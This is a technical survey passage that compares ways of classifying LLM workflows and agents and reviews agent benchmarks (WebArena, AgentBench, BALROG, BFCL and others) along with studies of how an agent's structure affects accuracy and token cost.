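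The distinction between workflows and agents helps developers choose a design. Anthropic recommends the simplest system that works. It suggests a workflow for well-defined tasks that need consistency, and an agent when the number of steps is unpredictable. Its later guide, *Building Effective AI Agents*, adds that agents adapt to feedback and intermediate results. That criterion excludes systems like ReWOO, in which a model chooses all the tools but cannot revise its choices in response to results.

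The main question in the Hugging Face post *Workflow vs. Agent* is what controls the next action during the run. This is a better test for borderline systems than the post's other one, which says a system follows a script if a developer can know all its branches and stopping conditions in advance, however many roles, retries and votes it contains. That second test would misclassify ReAct on HotpotQA. ReAct could search, look up a string or finish, and it had at most seven steps, so there were only 255 possible paths: 127 that finish and 128 that use all seven steps without finishing. A developer could list them all in advance, but ReAct is not a script, because nobody wrote the rule for choosing among them.

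When a model writes a plan and code then runs it without deviation, the post calls this an "AI-written workflow per task". If the system can revise the plan during the run, it starts to be an agent. Many real systems mix fixed and adaptive steps. A script can hand one open-ended step to an agent, an agent can call a fixed procedure as a tool, and most agents contain some fixed rules, such as stopping when the same tool fails three times.

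Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey on Agentic Multimodal Large Language Models*, which covers models that process images as well as text, express a similar contrast in symbols. In a fixed sequence of *T* model calls, the whole system is a composition of functions:

*f*_T ∘ *f*_(T−1) ∘ … ∘ *f*₁(*x*₁), where *f*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ) = model(*p*ᵢ, *x*ᵢ)

Here *p*ᵢ is the prompt that the developer wrote for stage *i*, and each output is the next stage's input. The alternative is a policy like ReAct's, in which each action depends on the current state. A router falls between the two because its first call determines which function runs second, but there are no further choices after that. The survey's terms are nearly the reverse of Anthropic's. It uses "MLLM agent" for the fixed sequence, which Anthropic would call a workflow, and "agentic MLLM" for the model that chooses its own actions.

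### When the structure is decided and how much of it can change

Yue and colleagues replace the split between static and dynamic with two finer questions about a system's structure, meaning its components, their connections and how information moves between them. The answers depend on distinguishing the template (the reusable design), the realized graph (the structure used in one run) and the trace (the record of that run). The realized graph can be the whole template, part of it or an edited version. The trace τ records the state, action, observation and cost at each step, along with any edits the system makes to its structure during the run. If there are such edits, the full realized graph is not known until the run ends.

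The three objects also appear in the survey's formula for judging a workflow. A workflow's value is the average of *R*(τ; *x*) − λ*C*(τ), where *R* is the quality of the result on task *x*, *C* is the cost and λ sets how much cost matters. The average is over tasks, then over the realized graphs the system might use for each task, and then over the traces each graph might produce. If every task has the same realized graph, the average over graphs drops out, and runs of the same task can differ only in their traces.

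The two questions are when the system's structure is settled and how much of it can change for a particular run. The answers usually go together:

| When the structure is settled | What can change for one run | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Offline, before deployment | Nothing | AFlow, which searches for a good workflow and then freezes it |
| Before execution | The system selects part of a larger structure | A controller that uses fewer agents on easy questions |
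| Before execution | The system generates a new structure | ScoreFlow, whose trained model writes a workflow for each problem |
| During execution | The system edits the structure | AgentConductor, which redesigns its team of agents after a failed attempt |

Only the top row is static. A system's row depends on when its structure is determined, not on when training took place, so ScoreFlow is dynamic even though its generator finished training before any user asked a question. A retry that the developer wrote in advance stays in the top row, while a system that adds a new checking component after a failure belongs in the bottom row.

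The extra categories help a developer choose how much flexibility to allow, and Yue and colleagues recommend the least that the work requires. Selection uses few resources and is easy to check because every part already exists, but it can't supply a tool or a checking step that the larger structure lacks. Generation suits tasks that need different structures, and editing suits settings where information that no plan could anticipate appears during a run. Each increase in flexibility makes it harder to validate the structure and control the budget.

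It is sometimes unclear whether a system is following a branch or editing its workflow. QualityFlow, a programming system, keeps most of its steps fixed and has a model check the quality of the work. Depending on the result, the system submits its answer, clarifies the problem, goes back or continues. Yue and colleagues place it in the bottom row, but a developer wrote those four options in advance, as with the retry. The main difference is that a model's judgement triggers the branch in QualityFlow, while a fixed condition triggers the retry. The survey's definitions don't make this distinction explicit, and it matters a great deal for loops like ReAct.

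### Rating the parts of a system separately

Another approach avoids using a single label. *Balancing Autonomy and Alignment* (Händler, 2023) proposed three levels of autonomy for systems of several LLM agents. At the static level, agents follow rules written by the system's designers, which may include alternatives. At the adaptive level, agents adjust how the system works within a framework the designers provide. At the self-organizing level, agents can shape that framework themselves.

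Händler applies the levels to twelve aspects of a system, grouped under task management, team make-up, collaboration between agents, and use of tools and data. A system can therefore have a fixed team that divides each task freely. Each aspect also gets one of three levels of user influence: none, preferences set before the run, or adjustments during it. This gives nine combinations per aspect, or 108 options in total.

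The term "autonomy" often covers both independence from the designers' rules and independence from the user. Händler uses it only for the first and rates user influence on a separate scale. Feng and colleagues define autonomy by how involved the user is, so a bridge agent that has to ask for approval before each search would have low autonomy. Händler would rate its autonomy no lower than that of the same agent without approvals, but would give it the highest level of user influence.

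Surveys of data-science agents, which clean data, fit models and write reports, also distinguish several properties. *Large Language Model-based Data Science Agent* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) contrasts static execution, which follows a predefined sequence exactly, with three kinds of dynamic execution. In just-in-time planning, the agent chooses each step after seeing the last result. Plan-then-execute separates planning from action. Hierarchical execution breaks a task into nested parts and includes tree searches such as LATS. A hybrid class covers systems that combine fixed and changing task assignments.

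Wang and colleagues define their plan-then-execute category loosely. They say the agent adheres strictly to its initial plan, but also that it refines the process in response to intermediate results. ReWOO only follows its initial plan, while LLMCompiler with replanning also makes refinements. Wang and colleagues also give MASAI, a program-repair system with specialised agents, two labels that seem to conflict. They list it among systems that adjust their plans dynamically, but also as an example of fixed rules for passing work between agents. Both can be true, because the first label describes the plan and the second describes the hand-offs.

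*LLM-Based Data Science Agents* (Rahman, Bhuiyan and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 systems and uses a simpler distinction between static and dynamic agents. Static agents follow a predefined pipeline, which makes results easier to reproduce, while dynamic agents create, revise and branch their plans at runtime. One of its examples of dynamic behaviour is switching to a different modelling approach after finding problems in the data. If a programmer wrote that switch as an if-statement, Yue and colleagues would call the system static. Rahman and colleagues don't address whether the model or a programmer has to write the branch. They report that most current systems mainly run code in controlled notebooks, with few feedback loops of any kind.

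### Seven systems under five schemes

The table applies these schemes to systems described earlier. The router in the table uses a model, not a rule, to label the question.

| System | Raj and colleagues | Anthropic | Yue and colleagues | Händler | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval pipeline | Host, static, single-step | Single model call with retrieval | Static (offline, no change) | Static | Static |
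| Router | Host, dynamic, single-step | Workflow | Dynamic (before execution, select) | Adaptive | Hybrid |
| ReAct | Model, dynamic, multi-step | Agent | Static, if the loop is the structure | Adaptive | Dynamic (just-in-time) |
| ReWOO | Model, dynamic, single-step | Workflow | Dynamic (before execution, generate) | Adaptive | Dynamic (plan-then-execute) |
| Reflexion | Host and model, dynamic, multi-step | Workflow around an agent | Static, if the loop is the structure | Adaptive | Dynamic (just-in-time) |
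| Graph of Thoughts | Host, dynamic (2025 only), multi-step | Workflow | Static (offline, no change) | Static | Dynamic (hierarchical) |
| SWE-agent | Model, static (dynamic in 2025), multi-step | Agent | Static, if the loop is the structure | Adaptive | Dynamic (just-in-time) |

Only some of these placements come from the sources. Raj and colleagues fully classify the retrieval pipeline and SWE-agent, and list ReAct as model-orchestrated and Reflexion as dynamic. Anthropic calls routing a workflow. The other cells are inferences from each scheme's definitions. The Händler column is the least certain because that scheme is for teams of agents and rates twelve aspects separately, while the table gives one overall level.

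The retrieval pipeline is the easiest to classify. It searches once and calls the model once, so its path is the same whether we count components, connections or calls.

The schemes classify the router differently because they differ on whether the path is everything the developer wrote or only the part that runs. Anthropic calls the router a workflow because all its branches are already in the code. Yue and colleagues look at the realized graph, which varies from one question to another because the system selects part of a larger structure. If a keyword rule replaced the model's label, the router would probably become static under their scheme, since the condition would then be in the template, like the condition for a retry. The router would also move down to Händler's static level, which allows alternatives set by rules. Anthropic's label would stay the same because its article accepts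 either kind of classifier.

ReAct and SWE-agent have the same control flow, yet Raj and colleagues would now separate them. ReAct is on neither of their path lists, but they class ChemCrow, which uses ReAct-style reasoning, as dynamic, probably because of the number of tools its model can choose from. Yue and colleagues classify neither ReAct nor SWE-agent, and their definitions allow two answers. A static template may contain loops and conditions, and every ReAct run uses the same small template of a model and some tools, connected in both directions. ReAct is therefore static if the path means this structure. But if QualityFlow changes its structure whenever a model's judgement sends it down another branch, then ReAct does too whenever it picks a tool, which would make it dynamic. Anthropic avoids this problem by classifying systems only by what directs the process.

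In AOrchestra, the model can start a new agent as an action, like calling a tool, and Yue and colleagues class this as editing during execution. A coding agent that can create other agents for subtasks would therefore be dynamic under their scheme, even if its main loop were identical to SWE-agent's.

ReWOO's planner writes a different sequence of tool calls for each question. Raj, Yue, Wang and their colleagues treat that sequence as the path, so they would all class ReWOO as dynamic. Anthropic's classification depends instead on the stages of planning, running the tools and answering, which are set in the developer's code. In its scheme, ReWOO most resembles the orchestrator-workers workflow. Timing also matters, because the model has complete control until the first tool runs and none after that until it writes the answer.

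Whether Reflexion's path is fixed or adaptive depends on whether prompts count as part of the path. Each new trial uses the same components in the same order, and only the notes in the actor's prompt change. Yue and colleagues treat prompts and memory rules as settings of a component, so under their scheme the notes don't change the system's structure. AgentConductor also learns from failed attempts, but it does change the structure, because it rewrites the connections between its agents. Raj and colleagues class Reflexion as dynamic because they look at how a system adapts to feedback, and a note can lead the actor to call different tools in the next trial. Under Anthropic's definitions, Reflexion's cycle of attempt, evaluation and retry is an evaluator-optimizer workflow, and a ReAct actor inside it is an agent.

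Graph of Thoughts is static if its path is the graph of operations that the developer wrote, and dynamic if its path is the chain of partial solutions that survive scoring. Raj and colleagues called it dynamic in 2025, and it would also be dynamic under Wang and colleagues' hierarchical category, which includes searches over partial solutions. Yue and colleagues' definitions suggest it is static, because "keep the best" is a fixed instruction in the template, even though its result differs every time.

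## What one-shot and multi-step benchmarks measure

Raj and colleagues list WebArena, AgentBench and BALROG under multi-step flow. These benchmarks provide tasks, an environment to attempt them in and a rule for scoring the result. Whoever runs the benchmark supplies the system under test, which need not be multi-step itself.

### Multi-step tasks and multi-step systems

One WebArena task asks when the user last bought shampoo. The answer is several pages deep in a simulated shop, so finding it takes more than one action. A programmer who knew the task could still write a script that follows four fixed links and copies the date. The shop would log several actions, but the script never uses a result to choose its next action, so it is static and single-step by Raj and colleagues' definitions.

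The reverse also happens. HumanEval asks for one Python function and runs tests on it, yet Reflexion attempted each problem over several trials. The type of test and the type of system can therefore combine in four ways:

| | System that acts once | System that acts, sees the result and acts again |
|---|---|---|
| Test that scores one answer | One model call on a school mathematics question | Self-Refine on the same question |
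| Environment that needs many actions | A plan written in advance and run on a website | A ReAct-style loop on the same website |

*AI Planning Framework for LLM-Based Web Agents* (2026) compares the two systems in the bottom row. On all 812 WebArena tasks, an agent that wrote its full plan in advance solved 36.3% and an agent that chose each step in turn solved 38.4%. The 17-task gap is about the size of the differences Bjarnason and colleagues found between identical runs on SWE-bench Verified. A WebArena score in this range doesn't show which kind of system produced it.

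How much an agent must adapt depends on what changes between runs. WebArena's sites respond deterministically and can be reset to the same starting state, so replaying a successful run should work again. BALROG generates its games afresh each time, which makes a recording useless. ComplexMCP uses a random seed to vary the data in its simulated software and when tools fail.

### WebArena

*WebArena* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2023) contains working copies of four kinds of website: an online shop, a discussion forum, a code-hosting site and a system for managing a shop's content. It also includes a map, a calculator, a notepad and a copy of the English Wikipedia. The sites use data taken from real ones, but testers run them on their own machines, so the pages don't change between tests. The agent receives the current page and replies with an action such as clicking, typing or switching tabs.

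WebArena's 812 tasks come from 241 templates, such as "create a {site1} account identical to my {site2} one". On the WebArena-Lite subset, Lee and colleagues found that their agent took 8 to 12 steps per task. For tasks that involve finding information, the scorer compares the agent's answer with a reference by exact match, by looking for required words, or by having GPT-4 judge whether the two mean the same. For tasks that change a site, a program inspects the result, such as by checking that the newest post is in the right forum and contains the right words. A few tasks are deliberately impossible, such as finding a phone number that the shop doesn't publish, and the agent should report that they can't be done.

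The best GPT-4 agent solved 14.4% of WebArena's tasks in 2023. Five computer science students solved 78.2% of a sample of 170 tasks, averaging 110 seconds per task. Changing the prompt affected the score nearly as much as changing the model. With an instruction to stop if a task seemed impossible, GPT-4 gave up on 54.9% of the feasible tasks and its score fell to 11.7%. GPT-3.5 scored 8.8% with the same prompt.

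Agents have since come close to the students' score. Steel.dev, which sells browser services for agents, runs a *WebArena* leaderboard that lists the top entry, OpAgent, at 71.6%.

### What audits found in WebArena's scoring

WebArena's scorer makes mistakes, so a score near the human level is hard to interpret. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma et al., 2026) re-examined 150 runs that the official scorers of five benchmarks had marked as failures. Two models judged every run, and human reviewers checked 104 of them, including all those the models disagreed on. The official verdict was wrong for 15.3% of the runs, either because the agent had succeeded or because the task was broken.

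In an audit of 23 recorded WebArena failures, 5 (21.7%) were really successes. In one, the scorer rejected the agent's correct list of the five posts that recommended a single book. If that rate held generally, an agent with an official score of 40% would have solved 40 + 0.217 × 60 = 53% of the tasks. With only 23 runs, the true rate could be from about 10% to 42%, which would put the agent between 46% and 65%. The audit did not measure how many recorded successes were wrong.

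The software company ServiceNow leads a corrected version of WebArena. According to *WebArena Verified*, its developers audited all 812 tasks, rewrote ambiguous instructions and replaced word matching with comparisons suited to the type of answer, such as a date or a price. This reduced false failures by about 11% on the one agent they tested. They also average the results within each template first, so that templates with more tasks don't count for more. A harder subset of 137 tasks costs 83% less to run. According to ServiceNow's *WebArena-Verified*, the scorer can work from a recording of the agent's network traffic, without the live sites.

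The evaluation in *Web$hell* (2026) uses the repaired version but covers only 789 tasks, because its team could no longer download the Wikipedia data that the other 23 need. The survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) recommends audited versions for any claim that needs high confidence. Another option is WebArena-Lite, which *WebATLAS* (2025) describes as quality-controlled. *WebATLAS* also takes the students' 78% as a sign that many of the original tasks can't be done, but half of the students' failures came from misreading the request, giving part of an answer or leaving the work unfinished, which makes that reading doubtful.

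*WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026), the direct successor to WebArena, contains 300 tasks for 20 simulated applications modelled on services such as Slack, Figma and Airbnb. Of these, 96 involve more than one application and 79 require the agent to use audio or video. The software returns to its starting state before each task. Kerboua and colleagues criticise WebArena for letting changes carry over, so that one task can affect the score of a later one. For example, a scorer that checks the newest forum post would read the wrong one if another task had posted in the meantime.

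| System on WebArena-Pro | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Codex with GPT 6.1 Sol | 62.3% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5.5 | 62.3% |
| OpenCode with Kimi 3.1 Pro | 60.7% |
| Generic Agent, best two models (Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma4 31B) | 30.3% |

The coding agents in the top three rows score about twice as high as the plain browser agent in the last row. The models also differ, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the host program.

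### AgentBench

In *AgentBench*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2023) combined eight environments into one test with 1,091 tasks, plus 269 for development. They ran 27 models with the same simple prompt, which required a thought and an action at each step, and allowed one trial per task. The table shows the models' average scores and GPT-4's scores, on a scale of 0 to 100. The last column is the fourth divided by the third.

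| Environment | Expected turns per task | Average of 27 models | GPT-4 | GPT-4 relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linux command line | 8 | 10.8 | 42.4 | 3.9 |
| Database | 5 | 13.0 | 32.0 | 2.5 |
| Knowledge graph | 15 | 13.9 | 58.8 | 4.2 |
| Card game | 30 | 12.0 | 74.5 | 6.2 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 25 | 3.5 | 16.6 | 4.7 |
| Household tasks (ALFWorld) | 35 | 13.0 | 78.0 | 6.0 |
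| Shopping (WebShop) | 5 | 30.7 | 61.1 | 2.0 |
| Web browsing (Mind2Web) | 10 | 11.6 | 29.0 | 2.5 |

The overall score is the average of the last column, which is 4.01 for GPT-4. The weighting stops the easy shopping tasks from dominating, but it also makes a score of 16.6 on the puzzles count more than twice as much as 61.1 on shopping. The weights are fixed, so a model tested today would still get a multiple of the 2023 average, not the share of tasks it solved.

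The environments also differ in how interactive they are. Zhou and colleagues point out that Mind2Web confines an agent to pages saved when its data was collected, so AgentBench scores the share of correct steps there, not whether the task succeeded. In the database environment, 53.3% of runs ended because the model used the wrong format, and the rules gave it no chance to correct itself. Those runs test following instructions more than using feedback. In the puzzles, by contrast, 82.5% of runs reached the turn limit or got stuck repeating themselves.

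Researchers still use some of the parts separately, as Bai, Miao and colleagues did with WebShop and ALFWorld in 2026.

### BALROG

*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024) combines six existing games, ranging from BabyAI, where an agent moves objects around a grid in about ten turns, to NetHack, a dungeon game that can take 100,000. The model receives a text description of the scene, sometimes with an image, and names its next move. If the move isn't valid, the benchmark plays a default move and continues.

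Epoch AI's *BALROG* reports that three of the games award 0 or 100 for each attempt, depending on whether the agent completed the task. The other three give partial credit, which in NetHack depends on how deep the agent gets and how much experience it gains. Each task has 5 to 25 runs with different random seeds.

When the benchmark was released, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best average, 32.6%, just ahead of GPT-4o at 32.3%. The best result on NetHack was about 1.5%, from OpenAI's o1-preview. Adding an image of the scene lowered GPT-4o's average to 22.6%. Gemini models scored zero on one game because Google's interface blocked its prompts as unsafe, so that score doesn't measure how well they play.

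BALROG makes the difference between setting and system explicit by accepting two kinds of entry. Teams can submit either a new model, which plays with the standard prompt, or a new strategy for an existing model, which changes only the agent's code. People still use BALROG to try out agent designs. In the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), for example, readers write an agent that reflects on its own play and run it on the games.

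Paglieri and colleagues also found that models often failed to act on what they knew. When asked directly, the models correctly said that eating rotten food in NetHack can be fatal and that leaving the dungeon at the start ends the game, but in play they often did both. A one-shot quiz would have given them credit for knowledge that they didn't use.

### Scoring one function call and scoring many

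The Berkeley Function-Calling Leaderboard (BFCL) tests models on both one-shot and multi-step tool use. In its single-call categories, the model gets a request and a description of one or more functions, and writes the call. The scorer parses the call into a syntax tree and compares the function name and each argument with a reference. Suppose the request is for Bridge A's opening year and the reference is `get_bridge(name="Bridge A", field="opened")`. A call with the two arguments in the other order passes, and a call that asks for the closing year fails. Li and colleagues point out that this method needs no real services, which makes it stable but less realistic. The model gets no result back, so the test can't show whether it would notice an error or use the year correctly.

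BFCL's multi-turn categories, added in 2024, run the model's calls on simulated software such as a file system. After each turn, the scorer compares the software's state with the state the reference calls would leave. It also checks that the model made the necessary calls. The model therefore has some freedom in how it reaches the right state, which the single-call test doesn't allow.

A comparison of states can also catch damage. In ComplexMCP, Li and colleagues count the items that the task should change (*T*), the items among them that the agent set correctly (*M*), and the items that it changed but should have left alone (*M*_b). They then calculate

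completion rate = *M*/*T*  misbehaving rate = *M*_b/*T*

and a run passes only if the first is 1 and the second is 0. If a user asks an agent to book a flight, message a friend and empty a shopping cart, *T* might be 3. An agent that does all three but also blocks the friend has a completion rate of 1 and a misbehaving rate of 1/3, so it fails. Checking only for the three requested changes would miss the mistake.

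BFCL's single-call and multi-turn categories use different tasks, so a gap between a model's scores on the two could come from the tasks instead of the interaction. To measure the effect of interaction alone, an experiment has to keep the task the same.

### The same information in one message or several

*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025) splits 600 instructions from existing one-shot tests into pieces called shards. In one instruction, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight, and later messages give the rate, the target and the melting one at a time. The right answer is 5 hours, since 8 of each hour's 20 snowballs melt. A model that answers before it receives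 the detail about melting will probably give 3 hours.

Laban and colleagues tested 15 models in three settings. In the first, the model received the original instruction. In the second, it received all the shards at once as a list, which checks whether splitting had lost any information. In the third, GPT-4o mini played the user and revealed at most one shard per message. Each model attempted each instruction ten times per setting, which made more than 200,000 conversations. These are the scores for GPT-4.1, out of 100:

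| Task | Original instruction | All shards in one message | One shard at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Function calls (from BFCL) | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| School mathematics | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
| Captions for tables | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

The average score across all models and tasks fell 39% relative to the original instruction when the shards came one at a time, but only about 5% when they came together. Every model did worse on every task when the shards came one at a time. The drop ranged from 34% to 50%, and the two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were close to the average. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting an instruction into just two messages was enough to cause the effect.

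The drop is more striking because the scoring favoured the conversations. A model could answer after every message and needed to be right only once, since the conversation ended at its first correct answer. The simulated user also always supplied everything the model needed. But real users rarely give their requirements one fact at a time, so the size of the drop may be different in ordinary use.

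Laban and colleagues attribute most of the drop to unreliability. For each instruction, they define aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% and unreliability rose by 112%. This difference is partly due to how aptitude is defined. On a pass-or-fail task, a model that goes from ten successes in ten runs to two still has an aptitude of 100 because its best runs still succeed.

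In their responses, models tended to propose a full answer too early, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then build on that answer even when new information contradicted it. Turning off random sampling cut GPT-4o's unreliability on the original instructions from 17.8 to 2.8 points, but about 30 points remained when the model received the shards one at a time.

A further test suggests that the earlier conversation lowers scores. On the four tasks scored as right or wrong, GPT-4o averaged 90.9 when it received all the shards in one message and 59.1 when they came separately. Repeating all the shards in a final message raised the second figure to 76.6. GPT-4o then had the same information as in the one-message setting, so the remaining 14-point gap is probably due to its own earlier answers, which were still in the history. A host could avoid this loss by collecting the user's requirements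 and starting a fresh model call, but it is difficult to know when the user has finished.

The experiment changes the number of turns but not the number of steps within a turn. In the function-calling task, for instance, the models wrote calls but received no results from them. A coding agent that reads a failed test also gets new information in pieces, but that information comes from software and usually shows what went wrong. The 39% figure therefore does not estimate what agents lose by working in a loop.

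It isn't an estimate for current models either, since the newest ones in the experiment date from spring 2025. The closest recent evidence is HiL-Bench, which tests whether an agent notices that information is missing and asks for it. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, Muse Wonder 1.0 leads with 79.7 and GPT-6 Astra has 65.3. MCP Atlas, on the same site, tests tool use over several steps and has a top score of 88.1. The two benchmarks use different tasks, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but strong models still make errors in recognising incomplete requests.

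### What a success rate leaves out

Most of these benchmarks report the share of tasks solved, which doesn't show how many attempts the system had. GPT-4 solved 78% of AgentBench's household tasks with one trial each, while Reflexion solved 97% of tasks from the same game with up to 12 trials and a signal of whether it had succeeded. A published score is therefore much more informative when reported with the number of trials and the source of any feedback between them.

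Repeated runs can reveal an improvement that the average understates. *BC-Bench* (2026), which tests coding agents on business software, reports both the mean over five runs and pass^5, the share of tasks solved in all five. Switching GitHub Copilot from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 raised the mean by 5.3 points and pass^5 by 11.9. The newer model improved mainly in consistency, which matters more than the average to a company that will run an agent unattended.

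Cost can vary far more than accuracy. In *CLASHarness* (2026), a benchmark of conflicts between agents that use computers, Claude Opus 5 passed 25.2% of tasks at an average cost of $2,631, and DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 19.8% at $32. Whether the extra 5.4 points are worth 82 times the cost depends on the use, and readers can't judge that from pass rates alone. The same model's cost also changes with how the host uses it, as it did when Lee and colleagues sampled extra actions at each step.

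The path a system took is harder to summarise. The two WebArena agents that were two points apart in tasks solved were 24 points apart in the share of their steps that succeeded. WebArena-Pro scores part of the path as well as the outcome. Its human-written criteria include required actions, such as opening a particular chat history. This can catch an agent that guesses the right answer, but it risks failing one that finds a legitimate route nobody expected. The benchmark therefore lets a language model make the final decision on criteria without a single clear answer, and that model's decisions also need checking.

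Complete traces let researchers find out why a run failed. In the audit by Dong and colleagues, 122 of the 150 runs were genuine failures. Mistakes in planning and in checking results outnumbered mistakes in carrying out an action, such as clicking the wrong button. Making the agents better at finding buttons would have fixed few of these failures, which could not be seen from the five benchmarks' success rates.

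## How accuracy and token use change with the structure

Measuring how much the structure contributes to a benchmark score requires running different structures on the same model and tasks.

### Six structures on the same models

In *Select-then-Solve*, Zhou, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested six structures on GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-Max and the smaller Qwen3-30B. They ran each structure on 761 tasks, 50 to 100 from each of ten benchmarks, for about 18,000 runs in total. Direct and chain-of-thought each use a single call, and Direct asks only for the answer. ReAct runs the usual loop for at most 15 rounds. Plan-Execute writes a numbered plan, then carries it out without rewriting it. Reflection solves the task, then criticises and revises its answer up to three times. In ReCode, the model writes a program with placeholder functions and fills them in. All except Direct and chain-of-thought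 could search the web and run Python.

The table shows some of GPT-5's results, in percent. GAIA's questions are general-assistant questions that often need web searches or files, and SEAL's are about recent events.

| Structure | Tokens relative to Direct | HumanEval | MATH500 | HotpotQA | GAIA | SEAL | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1.0 | 85 | 86 | 62 | 28 | 16 | 51.8 |
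| Chain-of-thought | 1.1 | 70 | 84 | 58 | 40 | 34 | 51.3 |
| ReCode | 2.8 | 95 | 86 | 61 | 38 | 10 | 52.5 |
| ReAct | 4.0 | 86 | 80 | 70 | 72 | 28 | 57.1 |
| Plan-Execute | 6.9 | 35 | 75 | 69 | 68 | 48 | 52.5 |
| Reflection | 9.4 | 85 | 69 | 67 | 58 | 46 | 54.2 |

ReAct has the highest average accuracy, 5.3 points above Direct. It uses about 14,000 tokens per task, compared with 3,500 for Direct, so each additional correct answer takes roughly 200,000 extra tokens. Nearly all the benefit comes from a few benchmarks. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Direct scored 88% and the best structure scored 89%. Extra structure can't supply knowledge that neither the model nor its tools have. On one question about braid groups, a topic in advanced mathematics, all six structures gave the same wrong number, though Direct used 5,300 tokens and Plan-Execute used 103,027.

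### Separating tools from adaptivity

ReAct scored 72% on GAIA, compared with 28% for Direct, which couldn't search the web. One question asked for the name of a character played by an actor from the Polish version of *Everybody Loves Raymond*. Direct and chain-of-thought gave two different wrong names, while ReAct found the right one after seven tool calls. The 44-point gain therefore reflects both access to tools and the freedom to choose each step based on the last result. Tools alone don't explain it, because ReCode had the same ones and scored only 38%.

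ReAct and Plan-Execute are a cleaner comparison because both had the same tools, but their structures differ less than their names suggest. Plan-Execute fixes only the plan, and the model carrying it out sees each tool result as it goes, whereas ReWOO commits to every tool call in advance. The comparison therefore tests whether it helps to write a plan first and keep to it.

The number of tasks limits how small a difference the comparison can detect. If a system's true success rate is 50%, its score has a standard error of √(0.5 × 0.5/50), or about 7 percentage points, on 50 tasks and 5 points on 100 tasks. The table gives the approximate standard errors of the main GPT-5 differences, treating the two scores as independent. The actual standard errors are probably somewhat smaller because the structures attempted the same tasks.

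| Benchmark | Scores | Difference | Standard error of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | ReAct 72, Direct 28 | 44 | 9.0 |
| GAIA | ReAct 72, Plan-Execute 68 | 4 | 9.2 |
| SEAL | Plan-Execute 48, ReAct 28 | 20 | 9.5 |
| HumanEval | ReAct 86, Plan-Execute 35 | 51 | 5.9 |
| HumanEval | Direct 85, chain-of-thought 70 | 15 | 5.8 |

ReAct and Plan-Execute differ by two tasks on GAIA, which is indistinguishable from chance. Their difference on SEAL is about twice its standard error, but if the two structures were equally good on all ten benchmarks, there would still be about a 30% chance of a gap that large on at least one of them. With Gemini, the SEAL result reverses, and ReAct leads by 62% to 35%.

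Chance can't explain the HumanEval gap, but planning may not be the cause either. Gemini solved 98% of the same problems with Plan-Execute, and Qwen3-30B scored 18% with Direct and 96% with ReCode. Since Qwen can write nearly all of the functions correctly, it probably failed with Direct because the scorer couldn't find usable code in its responses. Zhou and colleagues mention having to fix the output format for ReCode on this benchmark, and their prompts ask for the final answer in a mathematical box, which doesn't suit a Python function. A similar problem may have affected Gemini on MATH500, where it scored 82% with Direct and 12% with ReAct.

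Newer comparisons also find small differences between fixed and adaptive structures. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested whether models follow a bank's conduct rules, with 156 cases for each model and structure. A fixed pipeline got 90.5% of cases right and a tool loop got 88.8%. Adding a reviewer gave the highest score, 92.1%. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) compared ReAct with versions that add reflection or a critic, on planning problems where an invalid action ends the attempt. No difference remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

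### Whether a plan saves tokens

In Select-then-Solve, Plan-Execute used more tokens than ReAct, which seems to contradict ReWOO's large savings. Plan-Execute probably used more because its executor is also a loop, with up to 16 model calls, so the host still resends a growing history, and the plan adds more tokens.

Some plan-and-execute systems use fewer tokens than ReAct. In *MobilityBench* (2026), which tests agents on planning routes, ReAct generally passed more tasks than a plan-and-execute system with the same models but used about 35% more input tokens. Planning methods also vary widely in how many model calls they make. In *Consistent Plan-Act for Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026), Plan-Act made 1.06 model calls per action across four games, about the same as ReAct, while a method called TAPE made 6.29.

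An agent can be more thorough without using more tokens. *Cloud-OpsBench* (2026) ran the model GLM-5.1 in five structures to diagnose faults in cloud software. On one of the benchmark's cloud systems, Plan-and-Execute and the coding agent OpenCode had nearly the same diagnostic accuracy (0.62 and 0.63), but OpenCode collected more of the relevant evidence (0.71 against 0.50). Codex was more accurate, collected more of the evidence, and used fewer tokens.

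A token limit can also rule out a structure. *Thinking Costs Tokens* (Nolasque, Grey and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.4 mini on 1,000 questions about financial reports under 14 token budgets. One system retrieved evidence and made a single model call. The other planned its search, wrote candidate answers, had a program check their arithmetic and citations, and repaired the answers if the budget allowed. The budgets count an input token as 0.17 of an output token, in line with their prices.

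| Budget (output-equivalent tokens) | Single call | Planned and checked |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0% | 0% |
| 1,000 | 18.0% | 0.1% |
| 1,500 | 20.6% | 24.0% |
| 42,000 | About 40% | About 44% |

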